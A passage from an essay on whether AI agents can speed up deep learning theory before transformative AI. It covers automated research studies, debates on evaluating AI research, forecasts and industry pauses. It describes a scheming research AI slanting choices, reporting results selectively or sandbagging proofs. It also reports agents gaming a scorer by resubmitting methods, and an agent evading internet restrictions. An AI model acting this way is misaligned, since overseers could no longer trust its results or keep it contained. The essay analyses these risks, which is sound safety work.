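They then took the geometric mean, which for k benchmarks is the k-th root of the product c₁c₂…cₖ. Suppose a fault has three benchmarks with a perfect score of 1, and two methods give these results:

| Benchmark | Original model | Method A | Gap closed by A | Method B | Gap closed by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
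| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |

Method B has the higher ordinary average, 0.53 against 0.47. But its geometric mean is 0, because one of its results is 0, while A's is 0.46. The agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark rather than fit the quirks of one. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. They hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents to test whether improvements carried over. They did not carry over when agents optimized a single benchmark.

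With the full set of benchmarks, the best-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Another AI system then tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversations with the models, and the treated models did better in almost every comparison. In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on this kind of audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

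For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these faults each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do this. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents saw the score of each attempt and tried again, but the human volunteers submitted an idea once and never learned how it did. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and picking the best favours methods whose scores were too high by chance. If 150 methods all had a true score of 0.30, and each measurement were typically off by 0.03, the best of them would score about 0.38. The volunteers may not have been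 the strongest people in the field, and researchers at leading AI companies would have had more time and resources.

The agents relied heavily on published human work. For the fault of agreeing with users, 98 percent of their methods used versions of one approach from the literature. Starting an agent with a researcher's idea made no difference to the results, but agents without one had read the same literature. The study therefore shows that agents can find good variants of known methods quickly and cheaply. Model use cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour.

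### What separates the studies

The most obvious difference between the two studies is that Chen and colleagues gave their agents a measurable target. Each idea got a score, and a failed idea took up half an hour of training. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide whether a negative result meant that the idea was wrong or that the test was too small, and they often decided badly.

But the TabPFN question also had a measurable part, since anyone can score an alarm by how well it separates harmful shifts from harmless ones. Although the agent used such a score, it also chose the data, and it chose mostly artificial shifts. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people had picked and validated the benchmarks, decided what counted as damage and set aside the hidden test before the agents started. These steps are the experimental version of formulating a problem. The machines were also given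 the ReLU depth conjecture and VALG's one-bit problem in precise form.

Other differences may have mattered too. Chen and colleagues had five agents share their results, and each attempt began a fresh session with notes from earlier ones. The agents working on the unpublished papers lost track of their instructions over long sessions. The standard also differed, because Kirgis and colleagues asked for an original paper, and a conference reviewer might well have rejected the hundredth variant of a known training method. A direct test would be to give an agent the TabPFN question again, this time with datasets chosen by the researchers and a hidden test. If it then did much better, the measurable target would probably be the explanation.

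A program can score answers to some questions in deep learning theory but not others. It can score a prediction of how fast a new network's loss will fall, so an agent could improve its predictions overnight. But a high score would not mean the agent had found an explanation, because a formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any set of curves. A hidden test on a different kind of network would expose some of these formulas. Someone would still have to decide which networks are different enough for the test to be fair.

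### Checking research that has no proof

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that the answer depends largely on how well people can evaluate the research AIs produce. Developers use these evaluations to train models, and researchers need them to decide what to believe.

He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people check the results. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a measurement improved, as Chen and colleagues did. In "normal science", they rely on experiments and mathematics. In "conceptual research", which includes philosophy and much thinking about the far future, they can only think and argue, and they tend to keep disagreeing. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science because people could test it with experiments and mathematics.

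Under this scheme, most deep learning theory is normal science, which Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating. What it means for a network to have a goal is a conceptual question, unless someone draws testable predictions from a proposed definition. He suggests automating empirical research first, then using the automated research to improve methods for checking conceptual work. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps readers find them.

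A commenter on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that progress in AI capabilities ultimately has objective measures, such as revenue, while people must rely on their own fallible judgment to assess alignment. Alignment may therefore be harder to automate, however much effort goes into it. Carlsmith accepts much of this and says that people might not get a second try after a flawed safety argument.

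The rejected papers show a different obstacle, since the graders had no trouble evaluating them but the agents still failed to do the research. Reliable evaluation might eventually fix this, because developers could use it to train agents. Kirgis and colleagues note that an AI reviewer able to recognise good research could drive quick progress. But their AI reviewers saw only bad final papers, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised a good one.

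John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects the main danger to come from AI work that looks good but is wrong. His essay *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025) criticises research into keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are scheming. He thinks a disaster without scheming is likelier. In his scenario, a company asks an early transformative AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces "slop", plausible work with serious mistakes. Nobody can safely try the method on a real superintelligence, so the company believes it and goes ahead. Having the AI criticise its own proposal may not help, because finding arguments that convince a particular group of researchers is easier than solving the problem. Evidence that the AI is not scheming would not help either, because an honest AI can still make mistakes.

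Some readers replied that people will also test such systems on problems with checkable answers, and may reasonably trust an AI more on alignment if it is solving old puzzles in physics. Wentworth answered that the same AI could make real breakthroughs in other fields and still produce slop on alignment. Where checking is hard, human raters have predictable biases, and training rewards whatever appeals to those biases. He pointed out that AI is already best at mathematics and programming competitions, where checking is easiest.

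The record of 2026 partly fits this prediction. Models proved difficult theorems in the same months that Opus 4.8 wrote two papers experts rejected. But those papers convinced nobody, and the agents reported their negative results instead of hiding them, so the papers were not the kind of slop Wentworth fears most. The dangerous cases would be wrong papers that persuaded their graders, and this kind of test would count those as successes.

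Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of control research, agreed that it has limits but still thought it deserved a substantial share of safety research, about a fifth or more. He thought it was clearly useful to stop early AI systems from sabotaging research. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that their real disagreement was over how likely early scheming is and how hard it would be to fix, and that they had never debated it. Their positions are largely compatible, since an alignment team needs help that is both honest and correct. The post *Anti-Slop Interventions?* accepts Wentworth's argument and concludes that alignment and capabilities researchers share an interest in eliminating slop.

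### If the researcher has aims of its own

Bowkis and colleagues point out that even an AI system that means no harm can make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

A system that wanted people to reach a particular conclusion could mislead them without inventing data. An experiment involves many small decisions with more than one defensible answer, such as which dataset to use, when to stop and which results to emphasise. If each choice slightly favours the same conclusion, that conclusion can be wrong even though a reviewer finds nothing wrong with any single choice. Selective reporting alone can produce a false finding. If a test gives a false positive 5 percent of the time, 20 independent tests will give at least one false positive 64 percent of the time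 (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a report might mention only that one. Carlsmith adds that science's good record of catching errors comes from fields that rarely had to deal with deliberate sabotage.

A machine-checked proof leaves much less room for this, because the kernel rejects invalid steps even from a dishonest prover. Such a prover could still slant the definitions, assumptions or choice of theorem, but people can read those. It could also withhold a proof it had found, which Carlsmith calls "sandbagging". From the outside, this would look the same as an honest failure to find one.

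Researchers can give experiments some of the same protection. Chen and colleagues had each agent describe its method in a document that it could not change after seeing the results, kept the hidden test data out of its reach and had another AI system check the code. The agents still cheated occasionally, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but none of the confirmed attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring. Having a different team rerun an experiment from scratch with a different model is a stronger safeguard, but it takes more resources than running a kernel and does not show whether the experiment was the right one to run.

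### What agents could do for theory now

Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, describe a workflow that avoids some of the problems in both studies. A researcher supplies the question, the evaluation criteria and a plan. An agent runs experiments for hours or days, changing one variable at a time and recording everything in a report that the researcher reads and corrects. Their longest session ran for over 20 hours without human intervention. They warn that an agent may follow a bad direction for too long, and that the researcher must still check whether the results are correct and new.

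This arrangement suits theorists who already have precise predictions. For example, solving the equation for two-layer networks without nonlinear operations, τ da/dt = 2a(s − a), shows that a component of size s with a small starting strength a₀ reaches half its final strength at time

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

If each component starts at size a₀ = 0.001, a component with final size 4 should reach half that size at about 1.04τ, and one with final size 2 at about 1.90τ. An agent could train such networks and compare the measured times with these predictions. It could then change one thing at a time, by adding ReLUs, increasing the starting weights or switching optimizers, and record where the predictions start to fail. Theorists would learn which assumptions matter, and a person could check the findings by rerunning a few cases. The agent would not need good judgment about which questions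 are interesting.

Agents could also reject conjectures, as long as theorists decide in advance how much evidence is enough. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave up on ideas after tests that were too small. Suppose a theorist predicts that 30 percent of coin-collecting agents trained in a certain way will learn "go to the coin". Even if the prediction is right, five training runs will produce no such agent about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), so a research agent that stopped there could drop a true conjecture. With 100 runs, the share should fall between about 21 and 39 percent 95 percent of the time if the prediction is right, so a result of 5 percent would be strong evidence against it.

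The rejected persona paper already contains a small result of this kind. Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent trained a model on only the style of such answers, and the misbehaviour did not spread in the same way. Kirgis and colleagues considered this finding potentially interesting and counterintuitive, and a theory of generalization would have to explain it if it holds up.

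## Does the help arrive before transformative AI?

Research agents can already improve a score that people have defined, but they are poor at deciding what is worth testing. If doing this well requires a much better AI system, that system may arrive too late for alignment researchers to use.

### Why there might be no useful interval

The timing objection runs as follows.

1. The slowest part of a theory of learning is inventing the right concepts, such as a definition of a network's "goal" that a theorem could use.
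2. An AI system that could invent them would be one of the best researchers in the world.
3. Such a system could also improve AI systems, and companies would immediately use it for that.
4. So the AI that could finish the theory arrives together with transformative AI, and nobody has time to use the theory.

AI might automate capabilities research before it can invent the concepts that theorists need, because developers can improve capabilities by trial and error.

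The usual reply, which the student made in 2024, is that AI will get good at mathematics before it gets good at AI research, because a program can check mathematical answers. For a while, theorists would have an excellent AI prover while people still did most AI research, and people would supply the concepts.

This reply is weaker than it seems, because programs can also score much of capabilities research by measuring the loss, a benchmark result or the cost of a training run. The ease of checking therefore suggests that proofs and scored engineering will both come early and new concepts will come late. It doesn't show whether strong provers will arrive long before automated AI research, so we have to look at what has happened so far.

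### Mathematics since 2025

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 percent of its problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

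Epoch already knew the answers to those problems, so open problems are a better test. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a week later people adapted the counterexample's method to disprove another major conjecture. So people can sometimes build on AI-generated mathematics quickly.

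When that article appeared, AI had solved none of the problems in the two hardest categories of Epoch's collection of open problems, and the remaining Clay problems looked as far out of reach for AI as for people. Within weeks, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Zvi reports that the October manuscripts covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by Proof of Atlas.

### AI research over the same period

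The nearest equivalent for AI research comes from Anthropic, which announced in September that Claude was leading about a quarter of its research and development, up from below 1 percent in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leading" means that Claude does the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact level is uncertain.

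AI can lead a quarter of a company's work without making the company much faster, and outsiders took most of 2026 to agree that AI had sped anything up. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. About a month later, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much.

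Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. Its August risk report concluded that its models had not reached this threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, had already criticised an earlier version of Anthropic's case. It argued that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably.

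METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not surprise it. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the recent speedup to AI. It saw no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Zvi quotes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and thinks nobody should have been surprised by them.

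In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Both statements can be true because the first is about the company's research as a whole and the second is about a single model.

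Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details would show competitors how to go faster. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

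OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people setting the priorities. More than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

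AI has advanced quickly in both mathematics and AI research, but it has gone further in mathematics. By autumn 2026, a model could solve famous mathematical problems overnight with little human help, while in AI research models mostly assisted people, who still supply the main ideas. We would expect mathematics to come first if the reply to the timing objection is right.

### How long the interval might be

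Kumar expected a proof oracle by the end of March 2027. That is 15 months before the AI Futures date he cited for the automated coder (June 2028) and 21 months before the one for the superhuman AI researcher (December 2028).

His forecast for mathematics now looks slightly cautious. OpenAI's October model solved only about one in eleven of the problems it tried, but people had solved none of them. Kumar's oracle only has to be more efficient than people, so this model may already come close. However, OpenAI had not released it, so theorists couldn't use it. Released models may be fairly close behind. Zvi quotes one user whose agents had already solved some of the same problems with public models.

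The end of the interval may also have moved. Todd thought in May that it was too early to call an acceleration, but later extrapolated Anthropic's figures and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. If the interval began in October 2026 and ends in December 2027, it lasts about 15 months, the same as Kumar's shorter figure, but starts about half a year earlier. If it doesn't begin until March 2027, it lasts only nine months. Todd's extrapolation rests on a few months of data, and the last part of the work may be much harder to automate than the first.

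Theorists may not notice when the interval starts or ends. Anthropic's pace changed in about October 2025, and METR published its finding 13 months later. A theorist who waited for public confirmation that AI was speeding up AI research would have missed the first year of the speedup.

### Compressing a twenty-year programme

Suppose that a useful theory of deep learning needs 20 more years at the pace of human research. Let u be the unaccelerated share, the fraction of the work that AI does not speed up, and suppose AI makes everything else 20 times faster. The time needed is then

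20 × (u + (1 − u)/20) = 1 + 19u years.

Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows how long the theory would take or how much faster AI would make it.

| Share that stays at human speed | Years needed if the rest runs 20 times faster | Years needed if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14.3 | 14 |
| 45% | 9.6 | 9 |
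| 20% | 4.8 | 4 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 2 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 1 |

Once AI can prove theorems quickly, a modest improvement in how people formulate problems saves more time than an even better prover. If AI does its share of the work 20 times faster, theorists can leave at most 10.5 percent of the work at human speed and still finish in three years. Even if AI did its share instantly, they could leave only 15 percent, as the last column shows. But if AI kept the 20-fold speedup and also made the slow part twice as fast, for example by quickly testing the consequences of proposed definitions, the work would take 1 + 9u years, and the slow part could be 22 percent of the total.

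### How much of the work stays slow

Nobody has measured the share of deep learning theory work that AI does not speed up, but there are a few hints. One is Anthropic's study of 207,000 research sessions with Claude in August and September 2026. *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that researchers spend 7.1 percent of their working time on ideas and hypotheses, but that only 4.2 percent of their Claude sessions and 2.1 percent of their Claude Code sessions are for that work. If only that 7.1 percent stayed at human speed, the 20-year programme would take about 2.3 years.

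This is probably too optimistic for theory. The figure covers all fields, and theorists do much of their thinking about definitions while trying and failing to prove things. Jiang's failed proof from 2021, for example, led his team to suspect that the statement was false. If a machine does the proving, people may have to spend more time on ideas to get the same understanding.

Another hint comes from Anthropic. Staff who use its most capable internal model estimate that they are on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But METR found that the company's pace of progress had only doubled. By the same formula, a 12-fold speedup on part of the work doubles the overall pace if the other 45 percent doesn't speed up. A few months earlier, staff had estimated a six-fold speedup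 from a weaker model, which would put the slow share at 40 percent.

Anthropic's research got only a twofold speedup from AI. This estimate is rough, because people are bad at judging their own productivity and benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of research. Theorists might gain more, because they mostly don't need the large training runs that Anthropic's research does, or less, because Anthropic has far more money and better models than any theory group. A twofold speedup would cut a 20-year programme to ten years.

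The earlier cases suggest that the slow share of the work varies greatly within deep learning theory. The ReLU depth question needed little new formulation after 2021, and AI helped to prove the answer within about a month. For the input-convex networks, people took about two months to check and rewrite the models' proofs, but tools like OSVerify could shorten that considerably. Neither Kumar's critics nor ARC can say how long it will take to formulate the questions about goals and trained networks.

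Suppose that 12 of the 20 years are for questions that theorists can already state precisely, and that 10 percent of that work stays at human speed. The other eight are for questions about goals, and 60 percent of that work stays at human speed. The first part would take 1.7 years and the second 5.0, or 6.7 in total. On these assumptions AI would make theory three times as fast, but most of the time would still go to the questions about goals, which matter most for inner alignment.

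### The verdict depends on the forecast

These figures have to be compared with a deadline to show whether the theory would arrive in time to help alignment. The table assumes that theorists get a proof oracle at the end of March 2027 and that the 20-year programme begins then. The last column gives the largest share of the work that could stay at human speed with the theory still ready by the deadline.

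| Source | Event | Date | Years available | Largest share at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd's extrapolation | Nearly full automation of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 | 0.75 | Impossible |
| OpenAI's target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | 1 | 0% |
| AI Futures, as cited by Kumar | Superhuman AI researcher | December 2028 | 1.7 | 4% |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | 5.5 | 24% |
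| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Artificial general intelligence | 2047 | 20 | 100% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 | 23 | 100% |

If any of the first three dates is right, theorists have almost no chance of finishing in time. If Metaculus's date is right, whether they finish depends on how much of the work stays slow, and in my example above, where 30 percent does, they would narrowly miss it. If the Forecasting Research Institute's dates are right, human theorists could just about finish without AI, so the sceptic's original argument was wrong.

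The forecasts describe different events, which explains some of the spread. Metaculus, a forecasting site, also has a question about a weaker kind of general AI, and its July 2026 estimate was August 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could automate AI research long before it met that standard, so 2047 is too late a deadline for this purpose. Those respondents also assumed that such AI will arrive before 2100, and their median probability for that was 80 percent.

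The forecasts that predict later dates are also older. The institute ran its survey in April and May 2026, before the mathematics results of the summer and autumn, and has since acknowledged that its median expert seems to be underestimating progress substantially. People who followed the subject closely also underestimated it. According to Zvi, METR's team had expected to find little acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These errors are a reason to give more weight to the earlier dates. But none of the recent evidence shows that AI can invent concepts, so progress could still slow before AI automates all of the research.

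If the theory needs only ten years of human work, theorists could do about 13 percent of that work at human speed and still finish by AI Futures' date. Partial results, such as an estimator for trained networks, could help years before the theory is complete.

### What shortens the interval

Faster theory does not help much if capabilities research speeds up equally. Suppose that without AI's help, theory would take 20 years and transformative AI would arrive in 10. If AI doubles the speed of both, theory takes 10 years and transformative AI arrives in 5, so the theory is still late. With capabilities research moving twice as fast, theorists would need a fourfold speedup to finish on time. In the model above, at most 21 percent of their work could then stay at human speed.

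Theory could achieve this, because proofs take less computing than training runs and the October results show how much can be done in a few hours. But METR's finding concerns a company that uses its best models on its own research, and few theorists have access to those models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, all of them involved in the speedup. Kumar's fifth claim, that almost nobody was preparing to use large amounts of computing for safety mathematics, matters more if capabilities are already advancing twice as fast as before.

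New systems can also make a theory obsolete. If theorists need two years to explain a kind of network that engineers use for three, the theory is useful for one year. If engineers start replacing their networks every 18 months, the theory arrives six months too late. This problem may be smaller than it looks, because language models have used the same basic architecture, the transformer, since 2017. But training methods have changed more, and a theory of goals would have to explain them.

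### Pauses as extra time

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump disagreed. OpenAI had already paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Later that month it announced a wider pause for its most capable models, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. The wider pause also covered inference with tool use, so it could have stopped research agents working on theory.

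In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used AI Futures' model to estimate how much time such measures would buy:

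| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimated that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continued, would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. All the estimates are medians of wide distributions. The figures for the longer waiting period generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in AI models.

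For the 20-year programme, an extra two months would raise the share of work that can stay slow by less than one percentage point, and an extra two weeks would raise it by about 0.2 points. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. If, as he assumes, six more generations of Claude would take AI to dangerous levels once self-improvement takes off, the waiting periods would add up to 84 days.

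The delay figures leave out one advantage that waiting periods have for theorists. Anthropic's rule only forbids using the new model for research aimed at improving capabilities, so alignment researchers at the company could use it first. With Häggström's six generations, they would have the best models to themselves for a total of 12 weeks. Anthropic has not promised to use the time this way, and it would have to decide whether deep learning theory counts as capabilities research, because theory can also improve capabilities. The learning-rate recipe muP, for example, came from theorists and made training more efficient.

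A much longer slowdown could change the answer. Five extra years on top of AI Futures' date would give theorists 6.7 years, which would be enough even if 30 percent of the work stayed at human speed, as in the example with questions about goals. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI's help on safety research. The United States' lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.
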